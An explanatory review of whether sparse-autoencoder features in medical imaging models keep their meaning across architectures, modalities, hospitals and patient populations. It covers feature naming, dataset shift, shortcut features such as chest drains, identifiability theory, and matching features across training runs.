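# Do interpretable features in medical imaging AI carry over to other models, modalities, hospitals and patients?

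## What an interpretable feature is and what it means for one to carry over

In medical imaging AI, an interpretable feature is a quantity inside an image model that rises and falls with something a clinician can name, such as fluid around a lung, a pacemaker, a liver in a CT slice or a lymphocyte in a tissue section. Researchers extract these features from models that were not designed to contain them, so that radiologists and pathologists can see what a model responds to. They most often use sparse autoencoders, which were first used in radiology in 2024. Most early studies used one model and one collection of images, so they do not show what happens to the features when the model, scanner, hospital or patients change.

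### From image to embedding

Most current medical image models begin with an encoder, also called a backbone, which is a neural network that turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Large encoders trained on very many images, usually without diagnostic labels, are called foundation models because developers reuse them for many tasks by adding a small classifier on top.

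How much of an image one embedding covers depends on the field. Rad-DINO, an encoder for chest X-rays, produces 768 numbers for a whole X-ray. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, split CT and MRI scans into two-dimensional slices and obtained 1,536 numbers per slice from BiomedParse, a biomedical encoder, and 1,024 from DINOv3, a general-purpose one. A stained tissue slide is too large to process whole, so Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, divided slides into patches of 224 by 224 pixels, about 120 micrometres across, with one embedding for each. A pathology feature therefore describes a small neighbourhood of cells, while a chest X-ray feature describes the whole image.

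*Glyph* (2026), which describes a system for finding concepts in scans, reports and laboratory values, points out that a single number, or coordinate, in an embedding typically mixes unrelated clinical concepts. Reading the embedding one coordinate at a time therefore fails. The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the encoder stores a concept as a direction in embedding space, which need not line up with any single coordinate. The superposition hypothesis is that the encoder stores far more concepts than it has coordinates, so the directions overlap. The overlap causes little confusion between concepts as long as any one image contains only a few of them.

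For example, an embedding of two numbers can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart: effusion at (1, 0), pacemaker at (−0.5, 0.87) and enlarged heart at (−0.5, −0.87). If the first number is −0.5, the concept could equally be a pacemaker or an enlarged heart, and both numbers are needed to tell which.

Few studies check the assumption that real medical encoders behave this way. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, pasted two chest X-rays into opposite corners of a blank canvas and tested whether the embedding of the composite was a weighted sum of the two separate embeddings. Across 100,000 pairs, the fit was close, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means the same direction), though the weights varied considerably from pair to pair. This supports linearity for two separate films on one canvas, but it is weaker evidence of linearity for two findings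 in the same chest.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list, of which only a few entries differ from zero. Each entry, together with the direction it stands for, is a feature, and the full set is the dictionary. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, give the baseline form, which for an embedding $z$ runs in two steps:

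$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W(z - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d\,h + b_d$$

The first step subtracts an offset $b_d$ from the embedding and multiplies the result by the matrix $W$, which has one row per feature, to give each feature a score. The bias $b_e$ shifts each score, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. This step is the SAE's "encoder", a single layer much smaller than the image encoder that produces the embedding. The second step, the linear decoder, multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_d$, by that feature's activation and adds everything up to rebuild the embedding.

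In the toy case, the rows of $W$ can be the three directions. A film with a pacemaker alone scores −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and after ReLU only the pacemaker feature is left. A film with both a pacemaker and an enlarged heart is at (−1, 0), and the two correct features activate at half strength. This interference grows with the number of concepts present at once, which is why sparsity matters.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

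$$\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second charges for total activation, at a price $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Nothing in this loss refers to a clinical concept. Here the method parts company with concept bottlenecks and concept activation vectors, which start from concepts that a person has named in advance.

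The penalty also pushes the activations it keeps below their proper size. Abdulaal and colleagues therefore used a gated variant, which computes separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. Other groups drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) kept 32 of 15,000 in *CXR-LanIC*, which uses a close relative of the SAE to rebuild a classifier's internal activations from image and report embeddings. Vilars and colleagues selected the largest activations across a whole batch of patches, keeping an average of 64 per patch, so a crowded patch can have more active features and an empty one fewer.

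Another choice is the size of the dictionary, set by the expansion factor, which is the number of features divided by the length of the embedding. Abdulaal and colleagues used a factor of 64, which turns 768 numbers into 49,152 features. Some features are dead, meaning they never fire on any image. Abdulaal and colleagues had no dead features at the end of training, while Renzulli and colleagues, who used a factor of 16, found that 30 per cent of theirs were dead. Larger dictionaries also tend to break a broad concept into narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Matryoshka SAEs counter this by rebuilding the embedding several times, first using only a small set of features at the start of the dictionary and then using progressively larger sets, which forces the early features to be broad. In the BiomedParse dictionary that Wesp and colleagues selected, the median feature among the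 first 128 fired on about 40,000 images, compared with 1,200 for the median feature at the deepest level.

So the features found in an encoder depend partly on the settings, and even a second training run with the same settings can give a somewhat different dictionary. The usual training scores also don't show whether the features mean anything, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) argues for reconstruction and sparsity measures in general. Wesp and colleagues demonstrate this most clearly. They trained SAEs on the embeddings of a BiomedParse network with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the best SAE still explained 91.5 per cent of the variance. But these features were poor at recognising anatomy, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.65, compared with 0.907 for the trained network's full embeddings. AUROC is the chance that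 a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

### How a feature gets its clinical name

Training does not name the features. To name one, researchers run a large set of images through the encoder and the SAE and look for what the images that activate the feature most strongly have in common. In PICASSO, an earlier project that Vilars and colleagues describe, pathologists interpreted selected features of the tissue encoder Virchow2. Vilars and colleagues object that such review does not scale. Renzulli and colleagues instead used MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, and showed it 15 top-ranked images and 15 from the middle of the ranking. Wesp and colleagues, whose scans came without reports, gave the same kind of model both images and metadata such as modality, anatomy and age.

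Abdulaal and colleagues relied on report text. Their system, SAE-Rad, is the starting point in radiology, and they knew of no earlier work using sparse autoencoders for a task that combines images and language. They trained it on 239,931 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with their written reports. On average, 13.6 of its 49,152 features were active on each image.

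An example in the paper's appendix shows how a feature gets its label. The researchers retrieved the ten films that activated the feature most and gave their reports, without the images, to the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model counted seven reports of an enlarged heart and five of an abnormal aorta. Two of the ten mentioned neither. The resulting label was an enlarged heart together with aortic abnormalities, particularly tortuosity and calcification. This is narrower than the evidence supports, since half the reports mentioned no aortic abnormality. The instructions probably explain why. They required the most fine-grained description possible, with elements joined by "and", and did not allow "or". The label is also based only on the films that activated the feature most. Nobody checked what the feature responds to when it activates weakly, as it may on a great many films.

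For a new film, SAE-Rad then collected the labels of the active features, weighted them by activation, and had Claude turn them into a report. In a blinded reading of ten films, a radiologist edited or deleted 45 of SAE-Rad's 59 sentences, three of them for errors of significant clinical impact. For CheXagent, a conventional report-writing model, the radiologist edited or deleted 52 of 62 sentences, eight of them for such errors. The test was very small, with ten films and one reader, and it graded the labels and the report-writing step together. The researchers tested features more directly by raising or removing two of them, one for cardiomegaly and one for pacemakers, which they had picked by inspection. They decoded the altered embedding and used an image generator to draw the corresponding X-ray, in which the expected finding appeared or vanished.

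Later work measured how often automatic names succeed. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) examined MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They tested whether each description let a language model predict when the feature would fire on fresh examples. Of 16,384 features, 288 (1.8 per cent) scored above 0.75 on the F1 measure, and 46 per cent scored below 0.5, no better than chance. Wesp and colleagues report a better result, in which a judging model chose the right description from five for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features. But they tested only the 100 features that looked cleanest beforehand, and the judging model saw the same images from which the descriptions came. Bouzid and colleagues also drew their fresh examples from the data on which they had trained the SAE, so a good score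 in either test supports a name only within the collection that produced it.

### Three senses of carrying over

"The feature carries over" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

- **Reappearance:** a separately trained model or dictionary learns a feature that matches the first one.
- **Stable meaning:** the same feature still fires for the same clinical concept on images from a new source.
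- **Stable use:** the model's prediction depends on the feature in the same way on images from a new source.

Researchers might find a feature for an enlarged heart at a hospital that takes most chest films with the patient standing and the X-rays passing from back to front. A second hospital might take most of its films at the bedside, from front to back, which magnifies the heart's shadow. If the researchers train a new dictionary on the second hospital's films, with the same encoder, and find a feature that points in nearly the same direction, reappearance holds. But stable meaning fails if that feature fires for many hearts of normal size.

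A model may also use a feature differently at a new hospital even though the feature's meaning stays the same. Suppose the feature fires for enlarged hearts at both hospitals, and a classifier estimates the risk of heart failure. At the first hospital, setting the feature to zero lowers the estimate sharply. At the second, most patients with enlarged hearts also have congested lungs and the estimate is already close to its maximum, so setting the feature to zero barely changes it. An audit that only compared the feature's label with images would miss this difference.

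An example from ordinary photographs shows how a feature can seem to reappear in another model without doing so. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a feature in CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, that fired on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement of Copacabana. They searched for a counterpart in DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and found a feature that fired on the same Brazilian pictures. But the images that activated it most strongly in a general collection were of lamps. The two features would have counted as a match if they had been compared only on the pictures chosen to test for Brazil.

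Testing whether a model uses a feature requires an experiment. Stevens and colleagues encode an image, record the part of the embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct, change one feature, decode, add the unreconstructed part back, and compare the model's output before and after. Setting features to zero in this way is called masking, and raising or lowering them inside a running model is called steering. A reliably named feature does not always have the intended effect. When Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 with some of their best-named features, some changed the report as intended, while others altered unrelated content or had no visible effect.

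### Four changes, and a hospital that relies on the labels

Renzulli and colleagues say it remains an open question whether their features are robust to changes in architecture, modality, institution and patient population. These four changes pose different problems.

A new architecture has a new embedding space in which the old feature has no location, so researchers must first look for a counterpart. A new imaging modality, the physical technique that produces the image, may or may not require a new encoder, but some concepts are specific to one modality. "Liver" can in principle carry over from CT to MRI, whereas "abdominal CT" cannot and should not. When the hospital or the patient population changes, the encoder and the dictionary can stay the same. The feature is then still present by construction, but its meaning and use may change. These last two changes tend to occur together, since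 another hospital usually has different patients as well as different scanners, protocols and reporting habits.

These are also the changes that a buyer of such a system meets first. SAE-Rad and the MAIRA-2 dictionary both took their labels from MIMIC-CXR, whose films all come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2011 and 2016, as Tang and colleagues note. When an auditor elsewhere sees "enlarged heart with a calcified aorta" beside a prediction, a language model has distilled that phrase from ten Beth Israel reports. If the feature fires for something else on the auditor's own films, the explanation will still sound clinically sensible, and the auditor may approve a prediction they should have rejected. A radiologist could catch the crude failures by reviewing the local images that activate each important feature most strongly, but would miss a feature that matches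 its label on those images and no longer matches it at weaker activations.

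## Theory: how the link between a feature and a clinical concept can break

A named feature works like a diagnostic test. It fires or does not fire on each image, and the concept is present or absent. Two numbers measure how well the name fits. Sensitivity is the share of images with the concept on which the feature fires, and the false-positive rate is the share of images without the concept on which it fires. Both numbers are specific to a domain, meaning a source of images with its own scanner, preparation, protocol and patients. A feature has a stable meaning across two domains if neither number changes much between them.

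If the encoder and dictionary stay the same, the feature responds the same way to the same image. Any change in the two numbers must therefore come from the images or from how people label them for the concept.

### Five kinds of shift

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort the differences between domains by their cause. They distinguish the image $X$, the label or diagnosis $Y$ that a model should predict, and the patient's true anatomy $Z$, which nobody observes directly. Here $Y$ is the clinical concept. If disease shapes the anatomy and a scanner turns the anatomy into an image, the feature's sensitivity in domain $D$ is

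$$s_D = \iint P(\text{fires}\mid x)\; P_D(x\mid z)\; P_D(z\mid Y=1)\; dz\,dx$$

The first factor is the feature itself, which is the same in every domain. The second describes how the equipment renders a given anatomy, and the third describes how the disease appears in the body. Replacing $Y=1$ with $Y=0$ gives the false-positive rate. The formula does not include the prevalence of the concept, so a change in prevalence alone changes neither rate.

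| Shift | What differs | Example | Effect on a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | How anatomy becomes an image | A research MRI scanner at 3 tesla, then a clinical one at 1.5 | Both rates can change |
| Population | The patients' anatomy in general | Older patients, whose brains differ in size and appearance | Both rates can change, because the mix of easy and hard cases changes |
| Prevalence | How common the concept is | A referral centre, then a screening clinic | Neither rate changes, but the share of correct firings does |
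| Manifestation | How the disease appears in the body | A clinic that finds the same cancer earlier, as smaller nodules | Mainly sensitivity changes |
| Annotation | Who counts as having the concept | One hospital calls a trace of fluid an effusion and another does not | The firing stays the same and the measured rates change |

Castro and colleagues regard population shift as the mild case. A model that has learned the true relation between image and label stays valid for new patients if the training data covered patients like them. But they add that this may not hold if the model is too simple for its task. A single feature, with one weighted sum and one cut-off, is about as simple as a model can be. If an effusion feature tends to miss effusions in very large patients, its sensitivity drops at a hospital with more such patients, although effusion itself looks the same.

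Annotation can break the link because many features take their names from radiology reports. Castro and colleagues point out that a radiologist's conclusion may rest on blood tests or other results as well as on the image, so a feature named from such reports may be named after a diagnosis that the image alone does not establish. The way researchers select images matters too. A set of skin lesions with biopsy results contains only lesions that already looked suspicious to a doctor, so a feature that separates cancer from harmless moles in that set has not been tested on the ordinary moles that general practitioners see.

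### A scanner that moves every embedding

Suppose a new scanner adds the same vector $\delta$ to every embedding. A feature fires only when its input to the SAE's ReLU step is positive. If $w$ is the feature's row of weights in the SAE, that input shifts by $w\cdot\delta$ on every image, whether or not the concept is present.

Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, centred on −1 in images without the concept and on +1 in images with it. The feature fires when the input is above zero, which is two standard deviations from either centre, so it fires on 2.3 per cent of the images without the concept and 97.7 per cent of those with it. If $w\cdot\delta$ is +0.5, both centres move up by 0.5. The lower one is then only one standard deviation below zero, and the false-positive rate rises to 15.9 per cent. Sensitivity also rises, from 97.7 to 99.9 per cent, so a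 researcher who tested the feature only on known cases would see a slight improvement. But if one image in ten shows the concept, the share of firings that are correct falls from 83 to 41 per cent.

An offset of −0.5 does the opposite. False positives almost disappear and sensitivity falls to 84 per cent.

Only the part of $\delta$ along $w$ changes the feature's input, so the same scanner can badly distort one feature and leave another untouched. In dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest activations, the scanner can also set a feature to zero without changing its input, by raising other features' activations above its own.

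Encoders do respond to equipment. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that embeddings from the tissue encoder Phikon-v2 grouped by medical centre and not by whether the tissue contained a metastasis. This doesn't show that a real scanner adds a nearly constant vector, since it could also stretch the embeddings or move different tissues by different amounts.

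A constant offset can be corrected by subtracting each hospital's average embedding, but only if the two hospitals have a similar mix of cases. Suppose the scanners are identical, but 10 per cent of the images show the concept at the first hospital and 60 per cent at the second. With the centres above, the average input is −0.8 at the first and +0.2 at the second. The correction subtracts this difference of 1.0 at the second hospital as if it came from the scanner. Images with the concept then centre on zero there, and sensitivity drops from 97.7 to 50 per cent. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) raises the general problem that corrections that work for acquisition shift can fail under prevalence shift, and proposes identifying the type of shift before correcting it.

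### The same feature where the concept is rare

If a feature fires on 90 per cent of images with its concept and 5 per cent of those without, how often it is correct when it fires depends on prevalence. Among 1,000 images at a hospital where prevalence is 20 per cent, it fires on 180 of the 200 with the concept and 40 of the 800 without it, so 82 per cent of the images it fires on contain the concept. At a hospital where prevalence is 2 per cent, it fires on 18 of 20 and 49 of 980, and the share is 27 per cent.

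Although the feature has not changed, a radiologist who opened the images on which it fired would find the concept absent from nearly three in four. A damaging scanner offset would produce much the same result. Telling the two situations apart requires measuring the false-positive rate on local images without the concept and sensitivity on local images with it. Sensitivity is harder to measure because 1,000 images at 2 per cent prevalence contain only 20 cases, and an estimate of 90 per cent sensitivity from 20 cases is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

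If the two rates really are stable and the new prevalence is known, correcting the probability is easy. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, use a standard formula that converts a probability $r$, correct at prevalence $\pi$, into the one that is correct at prevalence $\pi^*$:

$$r^* = \frac{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\,r}{\frac{\pi^*}{\pi}\,r + \frac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi}\,(1-r)}$$

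With $r$ = 0.82, $\pi$ = 0.20 and $\pi^*$ = 0.02, the formula gives 0.27, the same as the count. An audit tool could show this number beside the label, because the label alone looks equally certain at both hospitals.

### A feature with the wrong name

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung with air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. So a feature called "pneumothorax" may actually detect chest drains.

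There is good evidence that whole classifiers make this substitution. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest films. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set and found a drain in 80 per cent of them. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, because nobody has treated them yet.

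A feature might fire on 95 per cent of films with a drain and on 1 per cent of films without one, whatever the state of the lung. If 80 per cent of pneumothoraces have a drain, the feature appears to detect pneumothorax with a sensitivity of 76 per cent. In an emergency department where only 10 per cent have one, its sensitivity is 10 per cent. It detects drains equally well in both places. In the scheme of Castro and colleagues, this is a manifestation shift if the drain counts as part of what the disease looks like in the body.

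The usual way of naming features cannot reveal the mistake. The films that activate this feature most strongly all show drains. If nine in ten drained films at the first hospital also show a pneumothorax, about nine of the top ten reports will mention one. SAE-Rad called a feature "enlarged heart" on the basis of seven reports out of ten. A true pneumothorax feature would produce almost the same list. Untreated pneumothoraces would distinguish the two explanations, but the drain feature does not activate on them, so they never appear among its top-activating images, even if they make up a fifth of all the cases in the collection. A language model reading the reports might well write "pneumothorax with chest drain", which is closer but still leaves unclear whether the feature depends on the pneumothorax or the drain.

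A reviewer could find the problem at the first hospital by looking at pneumothorax films on which the feature does not activate, which is roughly how the radiologist in the ChestX-ray14 study found it. This works only because some of that hospital's pneumothorax cases had no drain. At a hospital where pneumothorax and drains appear only together, no test on local films can separate the two concepts. Researchers then need films from elsewhere or films that they have altered. *RadEdit* (2023), for example, uses a generative model to edit images and stress-tests vision models on the results.

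Kina and Petersen give the most recent evidence on drains. They trained a network on films from CheXpert, another public chest X-ray collection, chosen so that three-quarters of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. On test films where drain and disease were both present or both absent, its AUROC was 0.995. On films with only one of the two, it was 0.23, so the network usually ranked a healthy lung with a drain above a collapsed lung without one. However, they could improve this result without retraining the network. They recalibrated the scores separately for films with and without drains, assuming the same pneumothorax prevalence in both groups, and the AUROC on films with only a drain or only the disease rose to 0.73.

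Recalibration within a group cannot create information about the lung, so the network's scores must already have contained some, hidden by the effect of the drain. An encoder may well represent both the drain and the collapsed lung, while a classifier on top of it may rely on the drain. A dictionary trained on that encoder could then contain a correctly named pneumothorax feature that the classifier hardly uses. The evidence is limited because the test set contained only 100 films and the drain labels came from another classifier. This recalibration also requires knowing whether each new film shows a drain.

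A proxy can also look like a difference between groups of patients. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that drains are not equally common in men and women in two chest X-ray datasets, and that pneumothorax classifiers perform differently for the two sexes. When the researchers balanced the data for drains, the difference in performance was no longer significant. Someone who saw only the original difference in performance might have looked for its cause in anatomy.

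### Why separately trained models might share features

In all these cases the encoder and the dictionary stayed fixed. A new architecture requires a new dictionary, which may not contain the old feature in any form.

One reason to expect features to carry over between models is that encoders trained on similar images for similar tasks need to learn similar things. A model that must tell one abdominal slice from another benefits from representing the liver, whatever its internal design. In language model research, the idea that different models converge on similar representations of concepts is called the universality hypothesis.

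Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a weaker version, in which individual features may differ between models but their arrangement is similar after a rotation. They paired each feature in one language model with the feature in another that fired most similarly on the same text, and discarded pairs that did not share a keyword among their strongest activations. They then compared the geometry of the remaining pairs with that of random pairings and found high similarity in the middle layers. Because of the keyword filter, this result describes only features that already had a plausible partner. The weaker version is also less useful to a hospital, because it suggests that one could learn a mapping between two embedding spaces but does not justify copying a feature's label to its nearest partner.

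Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn the intuition into mathematics. They assume that an encoder builds every embedding from a fixed stock of basic features, a few at a time, and ask what a dictionary too small to hold the whole stock will learn. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain basic feature $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all the features beyond the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers feature $i$ if

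$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different data should therefore share the features that are common in both. In a test on two text-embedding models, between 26 and 59 per cent of features matched across training sets.

If medical encoders behave the same way, features for the heart, the liver or a pacemaker should reappear reliably. The guarantee is weakest for rare diseases, which are often what a hospital most wants to monitor. The theorem also requires that any two basic features sometimes occur apart. If they always occur together, no dictionary can separate them, so a hospital where every pneumothorax X-ray also shows a drain may get a single feature for both.

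Convergence would not make the features clinically correct either. Two encoders trained on films where chest drains accompany pneumothorax may both learn a feature for drains. If they do, researchers may take the agreement as confirmation of the label "pneumothorax", when it only reflects the practice of treating pneumothorax with a drain.

### When a dictionary has only one solution

The argument against expecting shared features is that several dictionaries may describe the same embeddings equally well. A dictionary is identifiable if the data allow only one solution, apart from differences in the order and scale of its features.

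The earlier toy encoder, which represents three concepts with two numbers, can give very different films the same embedding. If all three findings are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the embedding is (0, 0). A film with none of the findings has the same embedding, so no dictionary applied to the embeddings can distinguish the two films.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives the classical conditions for unique recovery. Each embedding must be an exact combination of at most $k$ out of $m$ features. No two different combinations of that size may give the same embedding (the spark condition). The data must also contain enough examples of every possible set of $k$ features. With $k+1$ random examples of each set, the dictionary and the activations are unique with probability one.

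Real dictionaries are learned from far less data than the last condition requires. For SAE-Rad, there are more than $10^{54}$ ways to choose the 14 or so features active on a film from the 49,152 in the dictionary, and the researchers had about 240,000 films. The theorem therefore offers no assurance about this dictionary. That does not prove the dictionary is arbitrary, because the theorem gives an amount of data that is sufficient and possibly far more than necessary. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that checking the spark condition is computationally infeasible for large dictionaries.

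Recent work on SAEs relaxes some of these conditions and adds others. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires few features per input, nearly perpendicular directions and at least as many data points as features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery only under extreme sparsity, where an input almost never contains more than one feature. An intensive-care film with two tubes, a pacemaker and fluid in both lungs is far from meeting that condition because it contains several features at once.

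The most useful conditions for this purpose come from Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAE must reconstruct embeddings with little error, the data must sample the embedding space densely, features that occur together must point in sufficiently different directions, and they must occur in sufficiently varied combinations. The third condition has a precise form. For any activations $h$ on the features active in two observed inputs taken together, the dictionary $W_d$ must satisfy

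$$(1-\epsilon)\lVert h\rVert^2 \le \lVert W_d\,h\rVert^2 \le (1+\epsilon)\lVert h\rVert^2$$

for some small $\epsilon$, so that active features cannot cancel as they do in the toy example. Researchers can measure this on a trained SAE, which they cannot do for the spark condition. But it covers only combinations that occur in the data. If a second hospital has many patients with both a heart pump and a lung transplant, and the first had none, the guarantee from the first does not extend to their films.

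Nelson and colleagues also prove that a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable activations. They saw something similar in practice in pairs of SAEs trained on the same DINOv2 embeddings of ordinary photographs from different random starting points. Matched features pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.84, but the sets of features active on a given image patch overlapped by only 0.52, or roughly 27 shared features out of 40. With the modifications they tried, the overlap ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, and the version that reconstructed the embeddings best had the lowest overlap. Two dictionaries can therefore contain what looks like the same effusion feature, but that feature can activate on different films in each.

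The training data also influence how a dictionary divides a concept into features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that under the standard loss, which penalises total activation, an optimal feature never fires only when another one is active. Every large effusion is also an effusion, so an optimal dictionary cannot have one feature for effusions and another for large effusions. It may instead have separate features for small and large effusions, and training on another hospital's films could move the boundary between them. Dorrell also reports that real SAEs satisfy such constraints on their own training data but increasingly violate them as the test data differ more from it. Peng and colleagues conclude that a large enough dictionary recovers both the broad concept and its subtypes, but they limit the number of active features and do not penalise their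 total strength. Which result applies to a medical SAE therefore depends on how its developers trained it.

If the conditions fail, a feature's label applies only to the dictionary from one training run, and the encoder may have no single set of features that every run would find. To test a change of hospital, researchers should therefore keep the encoder and the dictionary fixed, since retraining adds differences unrelated to the hospital. To compare two encoders, they have to train a new dictionary, and a feature may then lack a counterpart either because the second encoder doesn't represent the concept or because its SAE divided the space differently. Training two dictionaries on the same encoder shows how much of the mismatch comes from the SAE alone. If 30 per cent of features have no counterpart in that test, the same percentage between two encoders is no evidence that the encoders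 differ.

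## Matching features between separately trained models

Two SAEs trained with the same settings can still start from different random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that many features from one such run had no close counterpart in the other. In any study that trains new SAEs to compare architectures, hospitals or patient groups, some features will therefore differ because of the seed alone.

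### Pairing features within one encoder

To count how many features have counterparts, researchers need a rule for pairing them. Features from two dictionaries for the same encoder are directions in the same embedding space, so researchers usually compare them by cosine similarity (0 means perpendicular).

Suppose two runs on one chest X-ray encoder give three features each. The features of the first run have names: effusion (fluid around the lung), oedema (fluid in the lung) and pacemaker. The features of the second run have only numbers. The cosines are:

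| First run | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Oedema | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pacemaker | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If each named feature is matched to its nearest neighbour, effusion and oedema are both matched to feature 1. Matching them one at a time, without reusing features, is no better, because effusion is matched to feature 1 and oedema is left with a match whose cosine similarity is 0.40. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. It pairs effusion with feature 2, oedema with feature 1 and pacemaker with feature 3, for a total of 2.25, compared with 1.90 when features are matched in order.

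The algorithm pairs every feature, however poor the fit, so researchers also set a threshold for what counts as a match. Two of the three features have a match at a threshold of 0.7, and all three do at 0.5. The studies below use both thresholds, and match rates at different thresholds cannot be compared.

### When only the seed changes

As Nelson and colleagues found, matched features can point in similar directions and still fire on different images.

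Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features also have the same effect inside the model. The study used everyday photographs from COCO and two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, the second of which learned from images with captions. An encoder processes an image in successive layers, and a dictionary can describe the output of any one of them. For each combination of encoder, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and used the Hungarian algorithm to find their partners in the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per combination.

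For each pair, Li masked the first feature, ran the later layers of the encoder, and recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output. Masking the partner gave a second change, $\delta'$. The pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum\lVert \delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25$$

over 500 photographs that had played no part in training. In other words, the two changes could differ by at most half the size of the first.

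| Encoder and layer | Features in dictionary | Strong matches | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 51% | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% |

A match is strong if the cosine is above 0.7 both between the two directions and between the two rows of $W$ that score the features. Almost no pair passed the test without a strong match, but at layer 6, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed. Li used the second row of the table to develop the test and the other three to evaluate it.

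Dictionary size mattered more than the choice of encoder. Halving the dictionary raised the share of strong matches from 51 to 79 per cent with the same encoder, layer and images, whereas replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP hardly changed it. Chance does not explain the remaining agreement, because none of 4,608 pairs passed the test when Li randomly shuffled the partners among the trained features.

A cheaper check needs only the layer where the dictionary sits. If $c$ is the cosine of the two directions, $\rho$ the cosine of the two features' activations across all patches and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths, then the relative difference between what the two features add to the embeddings is

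$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

Two features of equal strength with a direction cosine of 0.95 differ by 0.20, below the limit of 0.25, if their activations also agree at 0.95. If their activations agree only at 0.70, they differ by 0.67. A researcher who looked at directions alone would count both pairs as excellent matches. Calculating the difference from both directions and activations mispredicted the full test's result for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three evaluation settings, though Li added this check after scoring the main comparisons.

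Feature splitting explains little of the mismatch. Li also tried replacing each feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other dictionary. For features without a strong match, at most 11 of these replacements passed in any setting, so the second dictionary had not simply split the missing features into parts.

The evidence on names is limited because fewer than one feature in ten could be named using COCO's object outlines. Where both features in a pair had a name, the names agreed in all 201 pairs that passed the masking test, but also in 29 of the 30 that failed. So two features can share a name even when masking them changes the model's output in different ways.

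Li's SAEs were trained on 4,000 photographs. For DINOv2, this gave roughly a million patch embeddings, or about 170 per feature in the larger dictionaries. SAE-Rad, the chest X-ray system, had about five embeddings per feature. The real gap is smaller than this because patches from the same photograph resemble each other, but the seed problem could well be worse in chest X-ray dictionaries than in Li's.

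*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the features found in vision models more consistent between training runs. It builds each feature direction as a weighted average of real embeddings, which limits how far separate runs can differ. Whether this works is disputed. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), whom Li cites, attribute the method's stability to how it initialises the dictionary and to the metric used to score it. Two runs that start from nearly the same directions will tend to end with similar ones, whether or not those directions are right.

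### The match rate to beat

Suppose dictionaries trained on two different chest X-ray encoders match on 45 per cent of their features, while two dictionaries trained on either one with different random seeds match on about 75 per cent. Changing the encoder then accounts for about 30 percentage points of the mismatch.

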